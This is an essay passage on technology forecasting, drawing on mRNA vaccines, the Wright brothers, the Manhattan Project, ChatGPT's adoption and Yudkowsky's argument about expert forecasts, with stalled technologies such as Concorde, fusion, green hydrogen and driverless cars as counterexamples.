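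Companies had already started testing mRNA vaccines in people, against rabies in 2013 and influenza in 2015. *Breaking the mold with RNA* describes a partnership that Pfizer and the German company BioNTech formed in 2018 to develop a flu vaccine. But no mRNA vaccine had yet completed a large trial showing that it prevented disease.

### From genome to authorisation

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the sequence for their vaccine.

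| Step in 2020 | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| First injection in a trial | 16 March (day 65) | 23 April (day 103) |
| Start of the large final trial | 27 July (day 198) | 27 July (day 198) |
| First result on effectiveness | 16 November (day 310) | 9 November (day 303) |
| First US authorisation | 18 December (day 342) | 11 December (day 335) |

Britain had authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared. Both vaccines cut cases of symptomatic disease by about 95 per cent in their trials.

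Prior research contributed most to the first 65 days. For SARS, a related coronavirus that spread in 2003, American government researchers took about twenty months to go from the genome to a first injection of a DNA vaccine. For Zika in 2016, they took less than four months with another DNA vaccine. Some of the gain therefore came from better methods for gene-based vaccines in general, and some from mRNA and the ready-made design for the spike.

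### What the emergency added

After March 2020, most of the unusual speed came from how governments and companies ran the vaccine programme. By the end of July the US government had committed up to $955 million to Moderna's development work. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable if regulators authorised the vaccine, and Germany gave BioNTech €375 million. With this support, companies could build up production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This risked losing a great deal of money if a vaccine failed, but it saved the months they would have spent waiting for each result.

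Companies also overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another. They planned the large trials while the small ones were still under way, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. This removed much of the waiting between stages without requiring companies to follow volunteers for less time within a stage.

High infection rates shortened the large trials themselves. A trial of this kind ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill to compare the vaccine with a placebo. If each group has n people, a fraction r of the placebo group falls ill each month, and the vaccine prevents a fraction v of cases, the expected number of cases per month is

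n × r × (2 − v)

In a vaccine trial with n people in each group, a monthly infection rate of r and a vaccine that prevents a fraction v of cases, the expected number of cases each month is nr in the placebo group and nr(1 − v) in the vaccine group. With 20,000 people in each group, a monthly rate of 0.4 per cent and a vaccine that prevents 95 per cent of cases, the total is 84 cases a month. Pfizer's plan required 164 cases, which would take about two months at that rate. At a tenth of the infection rate, the same trial would take about twenty months. When the Zika epidemic faded in 2017, there were too few infections for developers to test whether their vaccines worked.

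Comparison with other Covid vaccines helps to show how much of the speed came from mRNA research and how much from the emergency. Oxford University and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to carry the spike gene. They gave their first injection on 23 April, the same day as BioNTech, and won British authorisation on 30 December, four weeks after Pfizer. Chinese companies moved at a similar pace with killed virus, a much older method. The emergency therefore explains most of the speed after the first injections, and a world without mRNA vaccines would probably still have had a vaccine by early 2021. It might have been less effective, since the Oxford vaccine prevented about 70 per cent of cases in its first combined results.

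CureVac, another German company, provides a rough test of how much Karikó and Weissman's discovery mattered. Like Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, CureVac's used lipid particles and the stabilised spike, but it was made with ordinary uridine. Side effects limited the dose to 12 micrograms, compared with 30 for Pfizer's and 100 for Moderna's, and in 2021 the company reported that the vaccine prevented only 48 per cent of cases. New variants were spreading during the trial, so the comparison is imperfect, but the modified uridine was probably important.

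Demand could speed up testing and manufacturing, but it could not replace a missing scientific component. By 2020, HIV had been a global emergency for more than three decades, but no vaccine had been approved despite large research budgets. Wartime demand for penicillin likewise produced little of the drug until the laboratory in Peoria found better moulds and better ways to feed them.

### mRNA after the pandemic

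After mRNA vaccines succeeded against COVID-19, other uses of the technology advanced at different speeds. American regulators approved Moderna's vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection, in 2024. They did not approve the first mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu until August 2026, eleven years after the early influenza trial.

Political support in the United States had weakened by then. In August 2025 the health department ended nearly $500 million of funding for mRNA vaccine development. Madad called this a dangerous reversal in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*. Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* reports that the cut affected 22 projects. Jeff Coller, an RNA biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told the site that he did not see the flu approval as a change in the government's attitude. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had long questioned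 the technology, as NPR's *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* (2026) noted before the approval.

Treating cancer was one of the original aims of mRNA research, and an mRNA cancer treatment first succeeded in a late-stage trial in August 2026. Reuters' *Moderna, Merck mRNA melanoma vaccine succeeds in first late-stage cancer trial* (2026) describes a study of 1,137 patients at high risk of their skin cancer returning. The manufacturer makes each dose for one patient, based on mutations found in that patient's tumour. Steinzor's *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (2026) reports that combining the treatment with Merck's immune drug Keytruda reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 42 per cent compared with Keytruda alone. The trial began in 2023, and researchers waited about three years for enough cancers to return, whereas the COVID-19 trials had their first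 results in under four months.

### Skilled people and finished components

British mechanical skill spread through apprenticeships. Employers who needed more skilled workers had to train them or hire them from other employers, so spending more money could not quickly increase the supply. French governments spent much of the eighteenth century trying to copy British steel and failed, partly because furnace workers learned by practice how their local coal behaved. Demand for machines also grew over decades, so each generation of engineers could train a larger generation. No single event set the pace, which is one reason the effect on national productivity was so gradual.

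Much of the preparation for mRNA vaccines, by contrast, existed as published findings, patented methods and a drug already on the market. Counting approved mRNA products in 2019 would have missed this preparation, because there were none. Companies could license what they lacked and combine the pieces within weeks. When a very large buyer appeared, production rose from trial batches in 2020 to more than two billion doses of the Pfizer vaccine alone in 2021.

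The contrast has limits, because manufacturing still depended on experience. Moderna announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but no other company began selling copies soon afterward. Afrigen, a South African company working with the World Health Organization, reproduced the vaccine without Moderna's help in early 2022, about two years after the first injection in Seattle, and only in laboratory quantities.

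## Why the preparation went unnoticed

A count of approved products would have missed the preparation behind mRNA vaccines. Preparation can also go unnoticed because a technology has very few users, people dismiss reports of it, a government keeps it secret, or it exists only in a form that most people cannot use. Better counting would help a forecaster with the first problem but do little about the other four.

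### Doubling from a very small base

Suppose the ratio of users to non-users doubles every year, which makes growth logistic. Adoption then takes about as long to rise from 0.01 per cent of the market to 1 per cent as it does to rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. In the first period the ratio grows 101-fold, from 1:9,999 to 1:99, which takes 6.7 years. In the second it grows 99-fold, from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes 6.6 years.

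In a market of 100 million people, growth in adoption from 0.01 to 1 per cent adds 990,000 users, while growth from 1 to 50 per cent takes the same time and adds 49 million. The table below also gives the chance that someone with 150 acquaintances knows at least one user, assuming users are randomly distributed.

| Year | Share of the market | Users | Chance of knowing a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1.5% |
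| 2 | 0.04% | 40,000 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 160,000 | 21% |
| 6 | 0.64% | 640,000 | 62% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 2.5 million | 98% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 9.3 million | nearly 100% |
| 12 | 29% | 29 million | nearly 100% |
| 14 | 62% | 62 million | nearly 100% |

The chance of knowing a user rises from about one in five in the fourth year to near certainty in the eighth, although the doubling time never changes. Real users cluster in particular jobs and cities, so many people outside those groups would meet their first user later than this.

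An opinion poll would not give much earlier warning. At a share of 0.01 per cent, nine in ten polls of 1,000 people would find no users. The seller's records would show the doubling from the first year. But the calculation assumes that growth will continue until most of the market has adopted the product. A product that doubles every year from 10,000 users to 80,000 and then stalls has the same record for those three years as one that goes on to reach 62 million.

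### Doubts about the Wright brothers

People can notice a technology while it is still rare if newspapers report its first success. Wilbur and Orville Wright made their first powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903, the longest covering 852 feet, but they won general recognition only in 1908.

Some scientists had told the public not to expect aeroplanes. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in a magazine article that an aeroplane could never land safely, because once the pilot stops, "he falls a dead mass." *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, by the Wright brothers' authorised biographer, Fred Kelly, describes how editors responded to the Kitty Hawk flights. A Dayton editor who also represented the Associated Press turned the story down. In 1904 the brothers began flying from a cow pasture beside an electric railway, eight miles from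 Dayton, and invited the local newspapers to watch. About a dozen reporters came, but the engine misfired and the machine covered about sixty feet. One or two returned the next day, but the engine still ran badly, and no reporters came after that.

The Wright brothers flew a full circle on 20 September 1904 and 24 miles in 38 minutes on 5 October 1905. People who had seen flights from the railway called at the *Dayton Daily News* to ask why it had printed nothing. "We just didn't believe it," its city editor, Dan Kumler, told Kelly years later. Other journalists believed the brothers but did not see why the flights mattered. One was unimpressed when Wilbur mentioned that the machine had circled the field, because Alberto Santos-Dumont had already steered an airship around the Eiffel Tower. Amos Root, who published a magazine for beekeepers, was one of the few people to grasp the difference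 between an airship and an airplane. He watched the first circle and sent an eyewitness account to *Scientific American*, but its editor did not use it.

*Scientific American* then treated the silence of the press as evidence against the Wright brothers. Its article "The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances" (13 January 1906, as listed in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wright Brothers Bibliography*) described "alleged experiments", according to Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016). The editors asked why, if the flights were real, "the enterprising American reporter" had not found out long ago. This reasoning was circular, since newspapers had ignored the flights partly because scientists said they were impossible.

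Scientific American dropped its sarcasm within three months. After the Wright brothers sent a statement to the Aero Club of America, the magazine's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) reported 160 flights in a neutral tone. Kelly omits this article and instead cites a reader's letter, printed that October, which argued that people might fly within a few years. This choice makes the editors look more stubborn than they were.

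Anyone willing to visit Dayton could have found out earlier whether the Wright brothers had flown. In December 1905 Henry Weaver, an Ohio businessman, went there for a relative in the French Aero Club. He interviewed a banker's family and a farmer who had seen the flights, and left convinced that they were real. Most of the club's members still doubted the flights after hearing his report, and several hoped that a Frenchman would fly first. In February 1906 the *New York Herald* wrote that the brothers "are in fact either fliers or liars", in a passage that Science 2.0 reprints.

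Writers disagree about how far the Wright brothers were to blame for the lack of attention. Kelly denies that they were secretive, but according to East Carolina University's account, they avoided reporters and photographers in 1904 and 1905 to protect their method of control. They invited the press in 1904 but asked visitors not to take photographs. After October 1905 they stopped flying for two and a half years while they tried to sell the machine, so doubters could question witnesses but could not watch a flight. Most of the silence up to 1905 was therefore due to disbelief, though the brothers' caution explains much of the delay afterwards.

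The US Army changed its mind before the public did. In October 1905, the month of the 24-mile flight, an Army board told the brothers that it would consider only a device already at "the stage of practical operation". In February 1908 the Army signed a contract to buy one of their aeroplanes for $25,000. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, reporters watched from a distance as the brothers flew again at Kitty Hawk that May, and *Scientific American* declared that there could be "no further doubt".

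On 8 August 1908, Wilbur Wright flew before a crowd at Le Mans in France. Ernest Archdeacon, a prominent member of the French Aero Club, had been sure that he would fail, according to Dayton History Books. The flight lasted one minute and 45 seconds, but it persuaded many Europeans who for nearly three years had doubted reports of a flight about twenty times as long.

### From fission to the bomb

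Secrecy hid only part of the preparation for the atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and physicists published freely on fission for most of the next eighteen months. They quickly saw that fission could cause a chain reaction if each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei. On 24 February 1939, a news service reported that an explosive chain reaction might be possible.

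In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs how physicists stopped publishing fission research. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had conceived of a chain reaction in 1933, tried in early 1939 to persuade colleagues outside the dictatorships to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to delay a paper. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. In March the group published evidence that fission releases neutrons, and in April it estimated that each fission releases three or four (the true figure is about 2.5). The April paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

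American physicists began censoring themselves as a group in June 1940, after Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before publishing them. The government took no part. Individual physicists were already holding back two important results. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Louis Turner had predicted that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. German physicists measured carbon incorrectly, abandoned it, and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

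A well-informed reader in the summer of 1940 could have known that a bomb was conceivable, but not that physicists were solving the main problems or, later, that the United States was paying to build one. That programme, the Manhattan Project, eventually involved some 130,000 people, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Most of them did not know its purpose. On 28 June 1943 the director of the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy at all, and security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and cases of loose talk, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Media Censorship* reports.

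Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* that press censorship was voluntary and the secret survived partly by luck. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a guarded town at Los Alamos, New Mexico, run by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Its reporter passed on local guesses that the laboratories were making chemical weapons, explosives or a beam that stopped aircraft engines. He had the place and the director right, but he did not know about fission research, so he could not tell which guess to take seriously.

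The public learned of the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. The Soviet government had known about the project for years through its spies. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov also noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

GPT-3 was public knowledge, but few people used it directly. OpenAI described the language model, which had 175 billion adjustable values, in a public paper in May 2020 and opened it to selected developers in June. It kept a waiting list for access until November 2021. Developers paid by the amount of text and usually sent requests from software they had written. In March 2021, OpenAI reported that tens of thousands of developers were using the model and that more than 300 applications ran on it. The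 developers were roughly one in 100,000 of the world's internet users. Many more people used the applications, often without knowing that they ran on GPT-3.

ChatGPT opened as a free website on 30 November 2022 and had a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which is much faster growth than doubling every year.

The basic method had not changed since 2020. GPT-3 and ChatGPT were both transformers, a type of neural network, and both had learned by predicting the next fragment of text. But OpenAI had made the models much easier to use. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it might answer a question with more questions. To make a later version, InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then used both to train the model. Raters preferred the answers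 of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion adjustable values to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a newer model, GPT-3.5, with further training of this kind on conversations.

These improvements alone do not explain the timing. Developers had been able to use InstructGPT since January 2022 and versions of GPT-3.5 for months, but the public had paid little attention. That changed in November, when anyone could hold a conversation with the model for free and without programming. A free chat page built on the GPT-3 of 2020 would probably have attracted many people too, but more of them would have given up in frustration.

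### Yudkowsky's argument about experts

In each of these cases some insiders knew far more than the public. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) that even leading scientists very often think a key technology is decades away when it will arrive within five years.

Yudkowsky gives two main reasons why people misjudge how close a technology is. The arrival date depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else judges from worse information. Experts also tend to judge a problem's difficulty by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks had barely managed five years earlier. At a conference where prominent AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very distant, he asked them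 to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because it lets everyone know that reacting is socially acceptable. He expects no equivalent signal before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people), because experts will be able to dispute every earlier sign.

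His three historical examples vary in quality. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright did admit telling Orville in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away (Todayinsci, *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). But he was recalling the remark seven years later, and he had made it after a disappointing season with gliders. He also kept experimenting, so the remark may reflect his mood more than a considered forecast.

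Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is a poor example. *The Times* of 12 September 1933 reported him as saying that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Yudkowsky presents this as a judgement about fission, but nobody discovered fission for another five years. Rutherford was discussing the bombardment of atoms with protons, and he was right that this was a hopeless way to produce energy. The first reactor was also nine years away, well beyond Yudkowsky's five. According to the blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford privately took atomic energy seriously and played it down because he feared a new weapon.

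Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure matches its source, Szilard's memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, where Fermi calls the chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, puts it at ten per cent. But the conversation took place within weeks of the news of fission, before anyone at Columbia had measured whether fission released neutrons, and Fermi was about to test the question himself. He ran the first reactor nearly four years later, in December 1942. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits he has lost the reference.

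The same memoir contains a better example, which Yudkowsky does not use. Szilard had spent five years looking for a chain reaction. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. The chemists in Berlin had found the evidence for fission that same month. Szilard heard about it in early January and reinstated the patent within weeks.

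Yudkowsky's four or five stories cannot show how often experts make this mistake, because he chose developments that did arrive soon afterwards. He accepts that people also called powered flight decades away when it really was. He claims that experts say much the same thing in both situations, so what they say is weak evidence of how close a technology is. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within five years, and experts call 95 per cent of distant technologies distant. If they also call 90 per cent of close technologies distant, hearing them say so lowers the chance only to 9.5 per cent. If they call just 10 per cent of close ones distant, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Estimating the real rate would take a large collection of forecasts, including correct ones.

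A forecaster with good judgement can still be wrong just before an event. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared forecasting such an event to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always twenty rolls, even just before the 1 appears. Likewise, if a discovery has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a good forecaster will say each year that the expected wait is fifty years, until it happens. This fits fission, which depended on an unexpected result, better than it fits solar panels, whose falling price anyone could follow.

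Experts have also expected technologies too soon. A reader discussing the essay on MetaFilter (2017) objected that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than they had been alive. A forum comment is weak evidence, but the early record supports it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. If experts err in both directions, their confidence that a technology is distant is a reason to be very uncertain about when it will arrive, but not a reason to expect it soon.

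Such uncertainty can still justify acting early. When Fermi gave his estimate of ten per cent, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

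## Long preparation that led to no rapid change

Historians seldom write about technologies that never took off, so most well-documented cases of preparation end in success. Studying only technologies that succeeded (selection on the outcome) makes preparation look more predictive than it is. Even if every take-off had followed decades of preparation, most technologies with such long preparation could still have never taken off.

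### What a list of successes leaves out

Bento and Wilson timed 16 technologies, all chosen because they had reached the mass market. They say their method cannot be used to judge a technology still in development. Some of their dates also depend on how large the technology eventually became, because one of their alternative end points for the formative phase is the year in which installations reach a tenth of their final total. If growth stalls at 400 power stations, the phase ends when the 40th opens, but if growth continues to 1,000, it ends when the 100th opens. By this measure, a technology that stalls can seem to have matured sooner.

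A forecaster also needs to know how many failures had long preparation. Suppose that researchers had followed 200 technologies from their first prototypes, and that 20 of them took off. Of those 20, 18 had at least fifteen years of preparation, and so did 108 of the 180 that failed. These numbers are invented. Writing T for take-off and L for long preparation, Bayes' rule gives

P(T | L) = P(L | T) P(T) / [P(L | T) P(T) + P(L | not T) P(not T)]

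= (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

Knowing that a technology has had long preparation raises its estimated chance of take-off only from 10 per cent to 14 per cent. If only 18 of the failures had had long preparation, the estimate would rise to 50 per cent. In both cases, a study of the 20 successes alone would show that 90 per cent had long preparation.

Nobody has a full list of failures, partly because firms abandon many technologies before selling anything. Famous disappointments cannot be used to estimate how often technologies fail, because people remember them for the size of the hopes they raised. They are more useful for studying what went wrong and how early anyone could have known.

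### High-temperature superconductors

Physicists had studied superconductors for 75 years when the record temperature for superconductivity jumped between 1986 and 1988. According to Grace, they had thought the leading theory, from 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, so the new ceramic materials came as a surprise. The important threshold was 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, a far cheaper coolant than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. Newspapers predicted levitating trains and power lines without losses, and in July 1987 President Reagan addressed a federal conference on commercial uses.

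But the ceramics were brittle, and current passed poorly between crystals that were even slightly misaligned, an effect that researchers at IBM measured in 1988. Manufacturers eventually found ways to grow a thin layer of well-aligned crystals on metal tape, but the tape is still expensive. In 2026 most hospital MRI scanners still use an older type of metal wire cooled with helium, and superconducting power cables cover only short distances in a few cities.

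Even cheap superconducting tape would have done little for the ordinary power grid. American power lines lose only about 5 per cent of the electricity they carry, and refrigerating a superconducting line would use some of the electricity saved. Anyone could have looked up the loss figure in 1987. The record temperature for superconductivity had tripled in a year, but buyers cared about the cost of carrying a given current over a given distance.

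### Supersonic airliners

Supersonic passenger flight was in service for 27 years but never became common. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, fifteen years after the first piloted supersonic flight, and it entered service in January 1976. It flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. By 1967 airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, and many people in the industry expected supersonic travel to become normal on long routes. Only Air France and British Airways bought any. They flew 14 between them and retired the last in 2003.

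Concorde lost to a slower aircraft, the Boeing 747, which first flew in February 1969, three weeks before Concorde did. The 747 carried about four times as many passengers and burned roughly a third as much fuel per passenger. That fuel saving mattered more when oil prices rose in 1973. The same year, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which ruled out supersonic routes across the country.

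The American government had good evidence that people would object to sonic booms. In 1964 it had military jets make more than 1,200 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. At the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise.

Work on supersonic airliners has resumed. The American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. No supersonic airliner was carrying passengers in 2026.

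### Nuclear power after its take-off

Nuclear power counts as a success in Bento and Wilson's sample, with a formative phase of 13 years. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had just over 100. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, so the decline began before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

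Rising costs were one cause. After adjusting for inflation, American reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice their first estimates, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost almost four times theirs. Builders were making each design larger and more complicated, and regulators kept adding requirements during construction. Growth in American electricity use also slowed, from about 7 per cent a year before 1973 to less than 3 per cent a year over the following decade, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered.

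Nuclear power did not stall everywhere. France built most of its reactors within about twenty years, to a few standard designs, and gets around two-thirds of its electricity from them. China is now building more reactors than any other country. But nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from over 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 9 per cent in 2024, when reactors produced almost exactly as much electricity as in 2006. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost.

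### Fusion and the wrong threshold

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, which requires an extremely hot gas called a plasma. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. Researchers track progress with the triple product, which is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and by the time it holds its heat. The record triple product rose roughly 10,000-fold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, doubling about every two years.

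Despite that progress, no fusion plant was selling electricity in 2026. A second measure, fusion gain (Q), helps to explain why. Q is the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. In 1997 the JET reactor in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a Q of 0.67. In December 2022 a laser laboratory in California reached a Q of about 1.5, releasing 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times what the fusion released.

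A power plant therefore needs a Q well above 1. Suppose the heating system turns 40 per cent of its electricity into heat in the plasma, and the turbines turn 40 per cent of the plant's heat back into electricity. For each unit of heat delivered to the plasma, the plant uses 1/0.4 = 2.5 units of electricity and generates 0.4 × (Q + 1) units. It generates as much as it uses when Q is 5.25, and needs a higher Q to run pumps and magnets and have electricity left to sell. A forecaster who expected commercial plants soon after Q passed 1 would have been using too low a threshold.

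The next large step, an international reactor in France called ITER, has also been slow to build. It is designed to reach a Q of 10. The governments behind it signed their agreement in 2006 and planned to switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule they announced in 2024, it will begin running on its full fuel mixture in 2039.

### Green hydrogen projects on paper

Producers make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. A Norwegian company was already making hydrogen for fertiliser this way in the 1920s, using hydroelectric power, but natural gas later became a cheaper source. Interest returned when governments wanted cleaner fuel for steelworks, chemical plants and ships. More than 60 countries have drawn up hydrogen strategies, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Green hydrogen* (2025).

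Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, followed 190 projects over three years and compared what companies had announced with what they built. Companies finished only 7 per cent of the capacity announced for 2023 on schedule. Of the projects already public in 2021, virtually none opened on time, 86 per cent were late and 14 per cent disappeared, according to Down To Earth's *Huge gaps between green hydrogen ambitions and implementation*. An update in IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, based on data from 2025, puts on-time delivery at 4 per cent, or 0.5 gigawatts out of roughly 12.

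Even so, announced green hydrogen capacity for 2030 nearly tripled in three years, to 422 gigawatts. The world had about 2 gigawatts installed at the end of 2024, so completing every project would require capacity to grow by about 140 per cent a year for six years. Even annual solar installations, a great success, grew by only a little over a third per year. Odenweller and Ueckerdt think the main obstacle is that green hydrogen is expensive and few customers will pay for it. They estimate that without a carbon price, completing the planned projects would take $1.3 trillion in subsidies, far more than governments have promised.

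### Driverless cars change columns

On 13 March 2004, fifteen driverless vehicles set out across the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, in a race run by DARPA, the US military research agency, for a prize of $1 million. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, none finished and the best covered less than eight miles. The agency announced another race the next day. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The winner, from Stanford University, took 6 hours and 53 minutes (DARPA, 2014). A contest on mock city streets followed in 2007.

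Google hired several of the contestants and began its own project in 2009. Forecasts then proved far too optimistic. In 2012 the company's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2016 the president of the taxi service Lyft expected most of its rides to be driverless by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of the following year. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. That winter, a researcher could reasonably have classed driverless cars as a failure.

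By then, Google's project, now called Waymo, had been running a small public ride service near Phoenix for two years with nobody in the driver's seat. Its paid rides soon multiplied.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 |

The first and fourth figures are from Oh, in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, the second is from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, and the third is from Waymo (2026). Rides grew fivefold in the first eleven months but only doubled in the next eleven. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. The November figure is only a lower limit, but it gives little sign that Waymo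 is close to that target.

Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides in California in September, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. But the cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1 per cent in the second.

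Regulators can also slow the growth. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November after three of its cars drove into a construction closure (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Apollo Go, a rival service run by China's Baidu, had a presence in 30 cities worldwide by October. Its operations in these cities range from road tests to full driverless service (虎嗅网, 2026, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？*). Baidu had said in 2025 that each car in Wuhan covered its direct running costs, but it suspended paid rides there after a number of cars stalled in late March 2026. In November it was still testing in one district before a phased return.

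Driverless cars are plainly no longer a failure. It is less certain that they are a rapid success, because Waymo provides about half a million trips a week, while Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips every day.

### Which warnings came early

Rising costs were one of the clearest warnings that rapid change would not follow. By the early 1970s, American utilities could see that new reactors were costing more than earlier ones, whereas solar panels became cheaper as production grew. The sign is imperfect, because solar prices stalled for a time and turbojet engines sold well even as their prices rose.

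Forecasters can also see early on that a technology lacks committed buyers, if they count only binding orders. An option on a Concorde cost an airline little to abandon, and a company can announce a hydrogen plant without a customer. The *Great Eastern*, an older example, was built to carry passengers to the Far East, but the demand never came and the ship ended up laying telegraph cable. However, forecasters using this test would also have dismissed penicillin in 1940 and mRNA vaccines in 2019, because neither had a large buyer until an emergency produced one.

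Regulation is harder to foresee because governments often act after an accident, though the nuisance or danger may be measurable sooner, as it was in Oklahoma City. Improvement in a rival technology is probably the hardest to predict. Supporters of fusion in the mid-1970s might have compared it with coal and nuclear power, but probably not with solar panels, whose price has since fallen about a thousandfold. A fusion plant that would have been competitive in 1975 might not be now.

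These signs are all easier to spot in hindsight. A fair test would apply them to technologies chosen before anyone knew their outcomes, and count false alarms as well as correct warnings.

### Failed or only late

Any of these technologies may still take off, so "no take-off after 40 years" is a more accurate description than "failure". The stationary steam engine took 85 years to get through its formative phase. Electric cars were common in American cities around 1900, nearly vanished for most of a century, and made up about a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024.

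The argument that a technology is merely delayed is stronger for some technologies than for others. Fourteen of the 16 technologies Bento and Wilson studied left the formative phase within 25 years of their first continuing sales. The current wave of hydrogen projects is only about five years old, so it is too early to judge it a failure. Supersonic airliners made their first scheduled flights fifty years ago, which makes a simple delay less plausible. The comparison does not apply to fusion, because nobody has yet made a first sale from which to count the years.

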